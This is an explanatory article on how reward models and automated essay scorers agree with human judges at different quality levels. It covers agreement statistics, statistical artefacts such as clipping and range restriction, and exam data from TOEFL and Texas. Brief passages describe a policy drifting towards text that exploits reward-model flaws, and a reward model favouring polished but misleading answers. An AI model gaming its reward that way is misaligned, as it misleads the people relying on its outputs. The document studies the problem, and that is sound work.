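# Where reward models disagree with humans across the range of response quality

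## Reward models, machine-scored essays and what agreement means

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of human judges to train a second language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This saves a great deal of human labour, but the policy learns from the reward model's errors as readily as from its correct scores.

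Those errors may cluster among middling responses, such as those that are partly right, or right but clumsy. Excellent and terrible responses are perhaps easy for both humans and reward models to recognise, while middling ones leave more room for disagreement. If a policy in training also produces mostly middling responses, the reward model would be least reliable on the kind of response it scores most often.

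A reward model's overall accuracy doesn't show where in the quality range it disagrees with human judges. A model that agrees with them on 70% of test pairs may do so at every quality level. Or, if the test has equal numbers of good, middling and bad pairs, the model may agree on 80% of the good pairs, 80% of the bad pairs and 50% of the middling ones, which is no better than chance. Measuring accuracy separately at each quality level helps only in part, because good and middling pairs can also differ in how similar the two responses are and in how often human judges agree with each other.

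### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic collected them. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model, saw two candidate responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. They also rated the strength of each preference. The researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike, so the training data excluded many near-ties and did not distinguish narrow preferences from strong ones.

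To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If response A has reward r_A and response B has reward r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that probability to 0.73, and a lead of three points to 0.95. Training makes the choices people made as probable as possible by minimising a loss, the average over all pairs of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response). The loss for a single pair is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point.

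Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change how well the model fits the data. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a reward of 2 for a poem and a reward of 2 for tax advice need not indicate the same quality.

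Developers then use the score to optimise the policy, mainly in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Bai and colleagues mostly used 16 responses. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the policy itself so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The policy can drift towards text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. They maximise the average reward minus τ times this divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, and Bai and colleagues still found serious failures when they optimised towards much higher scores.

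### An older form of the task

Automated essay scoring, in which software predicts the score a trained human rater would give an essay, poses much the same problem as reward modeling and has a far longer history. Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, Page distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities a judge cares about, such as aptness of word choice, from "proxes", the countable features a computer could use in their place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Research on reward models similarly distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score used in training, from the true reward, which is the quality that score is meant to represent.

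Page's first trial used 272 essays by American pupils in grades 8 to 12, each judged by at least four teachers. Thirty measurable features, which Page called proxes, predicted the teachers' judgements with a multiple correlation of 0.71. They included average word length and the number of commas. In a stricter test, Page fitted the program's weights to 138 essays and used it to grade 138 others by different students. He printed the correlations among the five judges, four human and one machine, and invited readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations all lay between 0.44 and 0.61, so the program agreed with the teachers about as closely as they agreed with one another, which was not very closely.

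The testing organisation ETS has used the essay-scoring system e-rater since 1999, including as a second rater alongside a human for essays on the GMAT, the business school admission test. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the usual method of the period, which was to take a few hundred essays on one question, have as many people as possible score them, find the features that best predicted those scores, and combine the features statistically.

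The largest public test of machine scoring came in 2012, when the Hewlett Foundation sponsored a competition on more than 22,000 essays from six US states. Shermis (2024), in *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses*, reports the results as quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. Across the eight essay questions, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.85 for pairs of human raters and from 0.60 to 0.84 for the machines. On short factual answers the machines did worse, averaging 0.72 against 0.89 for humans. The essay result drew publicity, but *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner* faults the original analysis for never defining the writing ability it was supposed to measure, and for counting short responses as essays. Shermis's figures support the second complaint, since responses to the four questions with a source text averaged only 120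 words.

Later systems replaced hand-picked features with neural networks that learn their own, and researchers now also prompt general language models to score essays with few or no scored examples. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies, most of them using GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97.

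In Texas, an automated engine, which is not a generative language model, has scored written answers in state exams since December 2023, and humans review a quarter of them. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 requests to rescore reading answers from that spring's exams. Human rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores. Machines had originally assigned 58% of those scores and humans 42%, so the corrections are not evidence against the machine alone.

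An essay scorer predicts a point on a fixed scale with a written description of each level, so researchers can measure how often it agrees with humans on, for example, essays that humans scored 3. Most reward models are trained on comparisons and have no such scale. Researchers need separate human ratings of quality to identify which responses are middling.

### Measuring agreement

In an imaginary example, a human rater gives five essays on one question scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and three machines score the same essays. The first machine's scores are squeezed towards the middle, the second's are all one point higher than the human's, and the third's match the human's except for one large error.

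| Machine | Its scores | Exact agreement | Adjacent agreement | Quadratic weighted kappa | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezed | 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 60% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Shifted | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 100% |
| One blunder | 1, 2, 3, 4, 1 | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 65% |

Exact agreement is the share of essays that both raters give the same score. Adjacent agreement also counts scores one point apart, which is lenient on a short scale.

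Quadratic weighted kappa accounts for the size of each error and for agreement by chance. *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula. Each pair of scores i and j on a scale with K levels has the weight (i − j)²/(K − 1)², so an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the amount expected if the same scores were matched at random. For the squeezed machine, the average squared error is 0.4. Pairing every human score with every machine score gives an average of 3.2, so kappa is 1 − 0.4/3.2, or about 0.88. In operational scoring, values above 0.70 generally count as acceptable and values above 0.80 as strong, according to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026). The shifted machine's kappa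 is above 0.70 even though it scores every essay wrong.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant shift does not affect it. Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, is the share of pairs in which the machine gives the higher score to the response that humans preferred. Five essays make ten pairs. The squeezed machine orders eight correctly and ties on two, and the table counts each tie as half. The shifted machine gets a perfect score on this measure. That is reasonable for a reward model, because adding a constant changes nothing in training, but it is unacceptable for an exam.

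These numbers mean little without a human baseline, which is how well a second human rater agrees with the first on the same items. A machine can agree with the average of two human scores better than the two humans agree with each other and still have a good deal of room to improve, because averaging cancels some of the raters' random error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) simulates two raters on a scale from 0 to 10, treating each human score as a true score plus random error. When the errors had a standard deviation of about three points, the raters' kappa with each other was only 0.48, while a scorer that knew every true score reached 0.80 against their average.

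### Quality level, quality gap and human disagreement

Three properties of a pair of responses can make it hard to judge: quality level (how good the responses are), quality gap (how far apart they are in quality), and human disagreement (how much judges differ in their choices). Suppose 100 people compare answers about how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and also rate each answer from 1 to 10.

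| Responses | Average ratings | Judges choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Two full, correct answers; the second misspells a word | 9.0 and 8.5 | 90 |
| "Six minutes" and nothing more; a friendly, detailed answer that recommends slightly too long | 5.5 and 5.0 | 55 |
| "Six or seven minutes, I think"; "Anything from three to twelve minutes" | 6.5 and 4.0 | 95 |

The misspelling pair and the "Six minutes" pair both have a gap of half a point. Everyone can see the small flaw in the misspelling pair, but people disagree over whether brevity or warmth should count for more in the "Six minutes" pair. The two middling pairs have the same average level, but judges find one of them easy to judge.

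A reward model that always favours the response most judges chose would agree with a randomly picked judge 90% of the time on the good pair and, on average, 75% of the time on the two middling pairs. No reward model could do better, but someone who grouped the results by quality level would report a weakness in the middle. The Bradley-Terry formula also makes it hard to tell a small gap from disagreement among judges, because it represents both with a single quantity, the difference in reward. A 55 to 45 split corresponds to a difference of 0.2 whether the judges were indifferent or strongly opposed.

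Possible causes are also hard to separate in real data. Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and found that their reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They offered three possible explanations: telling good responses apart may take more skill, the training data held few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Their analysis does not separate these, and it measured quality by the reward model's own score. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. There is some evidence of the opposite pattern in essay scoring. Shermis summarises a study by Wijekumar and colleagues of 2,200 schoolchildren's persuasive essays, in which ChatGPT was most reliable on the best essays and needed more work on both the middling and the poor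 ones. Neither study found that the machine did worse on middling work than on both good and poor work.

The claim that agreement collapses in the middle requires evidence of mid-range degradation, which means that machine and human agree less in the middle band of quality than in both the low and high bands, beyond any dip in the human baseline. Comparing bands also requires care because some measures of agreement change with the spread of scores even when the scorer's skill stays the same.

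A separate claim is that policy optimisation changes the probability of middling responses more than that of very good or very bad ones. Whether it does depends on what the policy tends to write and on how the training method turns rewards into updates. Either claim could be true without the other. A reward model might be poor at judging middling responses that a capable policy rarely produces, and large changes in the probability of middling responses would do little harm if the reward model scored them accurately.

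## Why agreement can vary with quality when the scorer's skill does not

A scorer can make errors of the same size and frequency at every quality level and still appear to agree with humans much better at some levels than at others. Anyone looking for weaker scoring of mid-quality work in exam records, grading experiments or tests of reward models has to rule out several purely statistical causes first.

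### Errors at the ends of the scale

Suppose a rater scores essays from 1 to 6, and their judgement is correct 60% of the time, one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time. If an essay deserves a 1 and the rater judges it a point too low, it still gets a 1 because the scale has no 0. Likewise, an essay that deserves a 6 still gets a 6 when the rater judges it a point too high. The rater therefore gives the correct score to 80% of the essays that deserve a 1 or a 6 and 60% of the others, although their judgement is equally good throughout.

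Real studies have no correct scores, so they can only compare one rater's scores with another's. Two independent raters of this kind agree with each other on 68% of the essays that deserve a 1 or a 6 and on 44% of the rest. Agreement between humans drops in the middle of the scale just as a machine's agreement with them would, so comparing the two in each band shows that the machine's drop doesn't reflect less skill there.

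The pattern also depends on how common each score is. The table below shows how often the second rater agrees with each score the first rater gives. In one column, equal numbers of essays deserve each score. In the other, 76% of essays deserve a 3 or a 4, 20% a 2 or a 5, and only 4% a 1 or a 6.

| First rater's score | Equal numbers at each level | Most essays at 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 68% | 47% |
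| 2 or 5 | 44% | 37% |
| 3 or 4 | 44% | 48% |

The raters behave identically in both columns. But when essays that deserve a 2 are five times as common as essays that deserve a 1, more than half of the essays with a first score of 1 deserve a 2, and the second rater usually scores those essays higher. As a result, agreement is no longer highest at the ends of the scale, and is now lowest at 2 and 5.

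Merging scores into bands adds another arbitrary choice. Suppose again that each level has the same number of essays, and that a researcher uses the bands 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The rater puts 90% of the low and high essays in the correct band but only 80% of the middling ones, because a middling essay can be wrongly placed in the band above or the band below, while a low or high essay has only one neighbouring band. With the bands 1, 2–5 and 6, the rater gets 80% right at the ends and 90% in the middle.

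### Correlation within a narrow band

Correlation has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how much the essays vary. Let r be the correlation between machine and human scores over all essays, and let u be the standard deviation of the human scores within a band, as a fraction of their standard deviation overall. The correlation within the band is then

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the machine's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.80 between machine and human scores falls to about 0.47 when the spread in essay quality shrinks to 40% of its original size. The errors are then larger relative to the real differences between essays and obscure more of those differences.

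This is the reverse of a correction that the psychologist Thorndike devised for selection tests. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem with university admissions in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. A university learns how well applicants do in their studies only if it admits them, so the correlation between entrance scores and later success among its students understates how useful the exam was. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

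The formula assumes that the two sets of scores have a straight-line relationship, that errors are equally large at every level, and that the researcher formed the bands from the human scores. Bands formed from a third measure need a longer formula that also includes that measure's correlation with each set of scores.

Dividing essays into equal-sized groups makes the problem worst in the middle. If human scores follow a bell curve, the middle third of the essays has only about 25% of the full spread, while each outer third has 53% because it includes a long tail. A scorer that is equally accurate at every quality level, with an overall correlation of 0.80, would then have a correlation of 0.58 in the low and high bands but only 0.31 in the middle band.

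Studies of machine translation show how large these effects can be. In one, experts gave marks out of 100 to 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen by three language models. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) compares these marks with automatic metrics, including BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to a reference translation. For the 30 translations from a book of drug recipes, the marks had a standard deviation of 26.2 and their correlation with BERTScore was 0.85. For the 30 from a more discursive work, nearly all of which were good, the standard deviation was 4.8 and the correlation was −0.10.

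The researchers conclude that automatic metrics cannot tell good translations apart. Range restriction explains part of that result, because the formula lowers a correlation of 0.85 to 0.28 at the narrower spread even if the metric's skill is unchanged. The observed correlation of −0.10 comes from 30 translations and has a margin of error from about −0.44 to 0.27, so 0.28 is only just outside it. The 0.85 is also uncertain, because two disastrous passages account for much of the spread behind it.

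*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) provides a firmer comparison because it tests many metrics on the same English-German translations with equal sample sizes. The rank correlation between one neural metric, xCOMET-XL, and human marks was 0.71 over all translations. It was 0.46 among different translations of the same text, which is closer to a reward model's task, and 0.25 when the researchers kept only translations without major errors. They suggest that the narrow range of marks and the many ties may explain the drop to 0.25. But the correlation for GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list a translation's errors, fell only from 0.46 to 0.37. Range restriction alone should have lowered two equal correlations by roughly the same amount, so the difference probably reflects something about the metrics themselves, perhaps how they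 treat ties.

### Sorting by a noisy score

Francis Galton noticed in the nineteenth century that tall parents have children who are shorter than they are, on average, and that short parents have taller ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* attributes this effect, called regression to the mean, to random measurement error combined with the selection of extreme cases. Both are present when a researcher selects the essays that a human scored very low.

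Human and machine scores can be put on a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate at 0.8, the best prediction of the machine's score for an essay that humans scored at −2 is 0.8 × −2, or −1.6. Some of those essays scored so low partly because the rater was harsh that day, which doesn't affect the machine's score. The machine therefore looks lenient on poor essays and harsh on excellent ones. But if we sort by the machine's score instead, the essays it scored at −2 have an average human score of −1.6, so the humans look lenient on poor essays.

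When researchers sort responses by human score, this effect lowers exact agreement mostly at the ends of the range, where scores tend to regress furthest toward the mean. It can therefore hide a real weakness in the middle, while clipping can make the middle look weak when it isn't. A study may contain both effects, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

Many machines also have a smaller spread of scores than humans do, because developers train them to minimise squared error, which favours predictions closer to the average. With the same correlation of 0.8, the ideal machine of this kind has 80% of the human spread. If it scores an essay 2 human standard deviations below average, the average human score for such essays is also 2 below, so its predictions are unbiased. When the essays are sorted by human score, the same machine appears badly biased, because its average score for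 essays that humans put 2 below average is only 1.28 below.

Weather and economic forecasters can be misjudged in the same way when people evaluate them only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. One made the best possible forecast, and the other added 2.5 to it every time. Over all cases, the first forecaster's average squared error was 0.67 and the second's was 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Similarly, a machine that overrates every essay could seem more accurate than a better scorer if both were tested only on essays that humans rated excellent.

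Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast, which avoids the distortion, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise advises grouping similar predictions and averaging the outcomes in each group. For essays, that means averaging the human scores of all the essays the machine scored 3. This average helps anyone who has only the machine's score and wants to know how far to trust it. It doesn't settle whether the machine scores middling essays badly, because the essays it scored 3 may include excellent ones that it scored too low.

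Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, show that when medical researchers compare two instruments, plotting the difference between the measurements against the standard one will always appear to show a trend, even where there is none. They plot the difference against the average of the two measurements instead. This works well when both measurements have the same spread, but the plot will still slope if a machine's scores are less spread out than the human ones.

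A cleaner solution is to have separate raters assign the essays to bands, and to leave their scores out of the comparison. Their errors are then unrelated to those of the machine or the human it is compared with. These raters still need to be reliable. *Regressive research*, an article on a similar problem in psychology, considers the extreme case of sorting people into groups with a test no better than a coin toss. The groups would then be alike in everything except their test results. Similarly, if a careless rater set the essay bands, each would contain much the same mixture of quality, and any real dip in the middle would vanish. Averaging several raters' scores to set the bands reduces this risk.

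### Close pairs

Pairwise accuracy depends on the quality gap between the two responses. A reward model is perfectly calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, such a model has the following accuracy.

| Difference in reward | Reward model agrees with a judge | A second judge agrees with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
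| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |

If the middling pairs in a test mostly differ by 0.5 and the good and bad pairs mostly differ by 2, accuracy is 88% on the good and bad pairs but only 62% on the middling ones, even though the model is as good as it could be on all of them. The model also beats the second judge in every row, because it always sides with the majority and a single judge sometimes doesn't, so only matching the human baseline would be a poor result for such a model.

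Real reward models can come close to this curve. Bai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the difference in reward and found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. Models can still err when the difference is large. On a separate set of test pairs, their model was confidently wrong three times, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, people had written both responses, but the model had been trained only on comparisons of machine-written text.

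Whether two responses of middling quality are close in quality depends on how the researcher builds the test. On a 1-to-10 scale, two responses that average 9 can differ by at most two points, while two that average 5.5 can differ by nine. Grouping pairs by their average rating therefore allows the widest gaps, and the easiest choices, in the middle. Requiring both responses to come from the same third of a bell curve has the opposite effect, because the middle third is less than one standard deviation wide and its pairs are therefore close together.

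Researchers can deal with this by matching pairs on gap, comparing middling pairs that humans rated one point apart with good and bad pairs that humans also rated one point apart. The gap has to come from human ratings, not the reward model's own scores. A model that could barely tell middling responses apart might give them all nearly the same reward and be right 55% of the time. If its small reward differences implied that same accuracy, it would be perfectly calibrated but of little use in the middle. Matching on its own scores would compare those pairs with good and bad pairs that it also scored nearly the same, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

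Human ratings of the quality gap between two responses are noisy too, and a one-point gap may not represent the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale. The share of judges who prefer the better response is a useful second check, since if judges split 75 to 25 on two sets of pairs, the sets are about equally hard for people.

### Correcting for human error

Errors in the human scores lower every ordinary measure of agreement, and they may be more common in one quality band than in another. Subtracting the human baseline does not always correct for this. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) tested that correction in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*. They simulated scores for 10,000 responses, so they knew each response's true score, and compared one fixed set of machine scores with pairs of human raters of varying quality.

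The same machine's correlation with the raters' average was 0.69 when the two raters correlated with each other at 0.40, and 0.86 when they correlated at 0.80. Subtracting the machine's correlation from the correlation between the two raters gave results from −0.05 to −0.30. When the researchers paired different machines with raters of different quality, ranking the machines by this difference put some nearly perfect ones below mediocre ones.

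Classical test theory offers a better correction. It defines the true score as the average rating from an unlimited number of raters. If two raters correlate at c, the reliability of their average is 2c/(1 + c), which is 0.57 for the poor raters and 0.89 for the good ones. Dividing the machine's correlation by the square root of the reliability gives its correlation with the true scores, which is 0.91 in both cases (0.69/0.76 and 0.86/0.94).

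Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) applies the same idea to the size of errors:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the machine does no better than giving every essay the average score. Researchers never see the true scores, but they can estimate the human error variance as half the average squared difference between two raters. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1.0, of which 0.3 is error, and the machine's mean squared error against single human scores is 0.4. Its mean squared error against true scores is then 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1. The true scores have a variance of 0.7, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or 0.86. Without removing human error, the result would be 1 − 0.4/1.0, or 0.60. In the simulation, PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82 however poor the raters were, close to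 the correct value of 0.80.

PRMSE can contradict the more familiar measures. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, mention a test question on which the machine had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. They break the measure into three parts:

PRMSE = ρ² − ρ²(1 − γ)² − δ²

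Here ρ is the machine's correlation with the true scores, γ compares the spread of its scores with the spread that would minimise its error, and δ is its average bias, measured in standard deviations of the true scores. The γ and δ terms matter for exam marks. But a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so these terms would mostly penalise a choice of units, and ρ is the useful term.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports PRMSE beside kappa for AI graders of school work, and lists robustness to the distribution of scores among its advantages. That robustness does not extend to comparisons between bands. In the example above, a machine whose mean squared error is 0.1 everywhere has a PRMSE of 0.86 overall, but 0.50 in a band where the true scores have a variance of only 0.2. It is fairer to compare bands by the mean squared error against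 true scores, before dividing by the variance.

The method also assumes that human errors are equally large whatever the true score, but people may find middling responses harder to judge. Researchers should therefore estimate human error separately in each band. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 randomly chosen responses with two human scores each, though 500 may do if the raters correlate above 0.65. With only 100 responses and poor raters, some of their estimates reached about 1.6 on a measure whose maximum is 1. Raters correlate less within a narrow band than over the whole scale, so it is safer to plan for 1,000 responses in each band.

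### A fair test in each band

A fair test of an essay scorer needs at least three independent human scores for each essay. The first, or preferably an average of several, sets the essay's quality band. The second is the score the machine has to match, and the third provides a human comparison. Within each band, the researcher compares how closely the machine and the third rater each agree with the second rater. Clipping and narrow bands affect both levels of agreement, so a dip in only the machine's agreement is much harder to attribute to them.

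The machine and the third rater must be compared against the same scores. Comparing a machine with the average of two human scores, and those humans only with each other, gives the machine an advantage. Uto calculates its size for a machine whose errors are as large as a single human's. On the Hewlett competition essays, the human raters' kappa with each other averaged 0.75, and such a machine would reach 0.81 against their average. On a set of essays by English learners, where scores were noisier, the figures were 0.50 and 0.58. The advantage grows with human disagreement, so if people disagree most about middling essays, this kind of comparison overstates the machine's relative performance most in the middle band.

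For reward models, the equivalent test uses pairs from each band with the same human-rated gap and compares the model with a second judge on every pair. To tell an accuracy of 75% in one band from 65% in another, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of pairs needed in each band is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.10²

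which is about 326. A fall from 75% to 70% needs about 1,250.

These figures are minimums because they apply to a comparison of two bands, while mid-range degradation requires the middle to be worse than both ends. Allowing for uncertainty in the human baseline also raises the number of pairs needed. If human agreement is 75% in both bands and the researchers measure it on a separate set of pairs, detecting a ten-point fall in the model's agreement alone takes about 620 pairs per band for the model and another 620 per band for the humans. Using the same pairs for both usually reduces the number, because pairs that are hard for humans tend to be hard for the model too.

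The pairs must also be independent, but pairs made from responses to the same prompt are not. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, it takes about 520 pairs to match the precision of 326 independent ones.

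## Operational exam records: agreement at each score level

In an early study cited in Klein (2008), *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers*, Powers and colleagues compared e-rater with human readers on about 1,800 essays for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. On a six-point scale, two human readers were within one point of each other 99% of the time, and e-rater was within one point of a human 93% of the time. Klein also cites a comparison on more than 2,000 essays, in which two readers' scores correlated at 0.86 with each other and one reader's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of another program, the Intelligent Essay Assessor.

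On the GRE essays, disagreements of two points or more were therefore seven times as common between the machine and a human as between two humans, though still fairly rare. But these figures combine essays of every quality. A program that gave every essay a 4 would be within one point on all the essays that humans scored 3, 4 or 5, so high adjacent agreement is weak evidence of skill at any one level. A better test needs a table of human scores against machine scores.

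### Low, medium and high TOEFL essays

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) provides such a table for 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Test takers wrote the essays in 2006 and 2007 in answer to eight questions, with 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 languages. At least two ETS raters scored each essay from 1 to 5. The public data give only the band of the final score: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

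Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model with downloadable weights, on 480 other essays that answered two different questions, then used it to score the 12,100 essays. This is a research model, not the engine ETS uses, but the essays and human scores come from the real exam.

| Human band | Machine: low | Machine: medium | Machine: high | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 766 (57.6%) | 562 (42.3%) | 2 (0.2%) | 1,330 |
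| Medium | 268 (4.1%) | 5,579 (84.9%) | 721 (11.0%) | 6,568 |
| High | 0 (0.0%) | 1,134 (27.0%) | 3,068 (73.0%) | 4,202 |

The machine put 77.8% of the essays in the right band overall, with a kappa of 0.70. It did best in the middle of the range on each of the eight questions, which is the opposite of a mid-range collapse. It was wrong by two bands only twice. Both essays break off mid-sentence in the public data, so the human raters may have seen a different text.

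The width of the bands and the number of essays in each can account for almost all of the machine's greater success with medium essays, so that success doesn't mean it judges them better. The table compares Gayed's results with the accuracy predicted by a simple model, in which human and machine scores both follow bell curves, the correlation between them is 0.87, and errors are the same size at every level. The model divides both curves into bands that hold the same shares of essays as the real ones. The table also shows what the model predicts for bands that are equal thirds.

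| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gayed's results | 58% | 85% | 73% |
| Equal skill throughout, TOEFL bands | 56% | 85% | 73% |
| Equal skill throughout, equal thirds | 78% | 58% | 78% |

A machine that was equally accurate at every score level would thus produce almost exactly the pattern that Gayed found. The medium band is wide and holds more than half of the essays, so many are far from either boundary. The low band holds only 11%, and most of those are close to the boundary with medium. If each band held a third of the essays, agreement on the same scores would fall sharply in the middle band.

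Sorting by the machine's bands instead makes the differences much smaller. Human raters agreed with 74% of the machine's low ratings, 77% of its medium ratings and 81% of its high ratings. The TOEFL data therefore show no sign that the machine is worse at judging medium essays. They can't rule out a small weakness, partly because the public data don't include the individual raters' scores needed to calculate how often two humans agreed in each band. The three bands are also too broad to show whether the machine confuses a 2.5 with a 3.5.

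The band where the machine agreed most often with human raters also differed between German and Japanese speakers. Raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, and the machine agreed on 86% of those but only 64% of the medium ones. They put only 17% of the Japanese speakers' essays in the high band, and the machine agreed on 52% of those and 92% of the medium ones.

The machine gave German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers within every band, which pushed German speakers' essays up across the band boundaries and Japanese speakers' essays down. Gayed suggests that the German speakers' essays may have been better than others in the same band, or that the machine may have reacted to features of writing that come from a person's first language. The number of training essays from each language group did not explain the difference, because the machine scored Korean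 speakers lower than Spanish speakers even though the two groups had written similar numbers.

### Human checks in the Texas exams

Exam records from Texas include a second human score for many responses, so they can provide a human baseline. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state scored about 9.7 million written responses to its reading and language arts tests. Each grade had two short-answer questions and one essay.

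The contractor Cambium Assessment first trained its scoring engine on responses from earlier trials of the questions. The engine then scored every response except those that simple filters marked as blank or otherwise unscorable. Human readers also scored a random sample of about 10% of responses, without seeing the engine's scores. Cambium used some of these human scores to retrain the engine, which then scored everything again.

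A separate confidence model selected further responses for human scoring. Cambium fitted this statistical model to responses with known human scores to predict, from the engine's outputs, whether the engine's score would match the human one. For instance, a match is less likely when the engine assigns almost equal probability to a 2 and a 3 than when it assigns a much higher probability to a 2.

The original and retrained engines each flagged the responses with the least certain scores, about a tenth of the total, for human readers. The two groups only partly overlapped, so about 16% of all responses went to humans for this reason. Human readers also scored a random sample as a check and some unusual responses, which brought their share to 28% of the total. Their scores replaced the engine's.

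The table shows exact agreement in the random sample (more than 900,000 responses) and the low-confidence sample (about 1.6 million), averaged across questions. For essays, the figures refer to single ratings of ideas, from 0 to 3, and of conventions such as spelling and grammar, from 0 to 2. The engine has two models for each of these ratings, one trained on the first rater's scores and one on the second's, and the table averages their results.

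| | Random: two humans | Random: engine and human | Low confidence: two humans | Low confidence: engine and human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers worth 1 point | 93.9% | 95.7% | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Short answers worth 2 points | 75.8% | 78.5% | 69.4% | 60.4% |
| Essay ratings | 66.5% | 68.5% | 54.9% | 53.8% |

In the random sample, the engine agreed with humans slightly more often than humans agreed with each other, but it had some advantages. Cambium had trained it on part of the sample, and its short-answer scores were compared with final human scores, some of which an expert had corrected after two readers disagreed.

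On the two-point short answers, agreement between humans was about 6 points lower in the low-confidence sample than in the random one, while the engine's agreement with humans was 18 points lower, so many of these answers were evidently harder for the engine than for people. On essays, human agreement was almost 12 points lower and the engine's was about 15 points lower, so the two rates were nearly equal. The essays that the engine scored with low confidence were mostly difficult for human readers too.

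The report's appendices also show which scores the uncertain responses received. The next table gives the percentages for the ideas score, averaged over the eight essay questions. This score runs from 0 to 6 because Texas normally adds two readers' ratings together.

| Ideas score | Random sample, by humans | Low-confidence sample, by humans | Low-confidence sample, by engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 38% | 28% | 20% |
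| 2–4 | 43% | 63% | 72% |
| 5–6 | 18% | 10% | 8% |

An essay that humans scored from 2 to 4 was about twice as likely to be in the low-confidence sample as one they scored 0 or 1, and nearly three times as likely as one they scored 5 or 6. The pattern was weaker for short answers scored out of 2. Humans gave 37% of these answers the middle score of 1 in the random sample, compared with 49% in the low-confidence sample.

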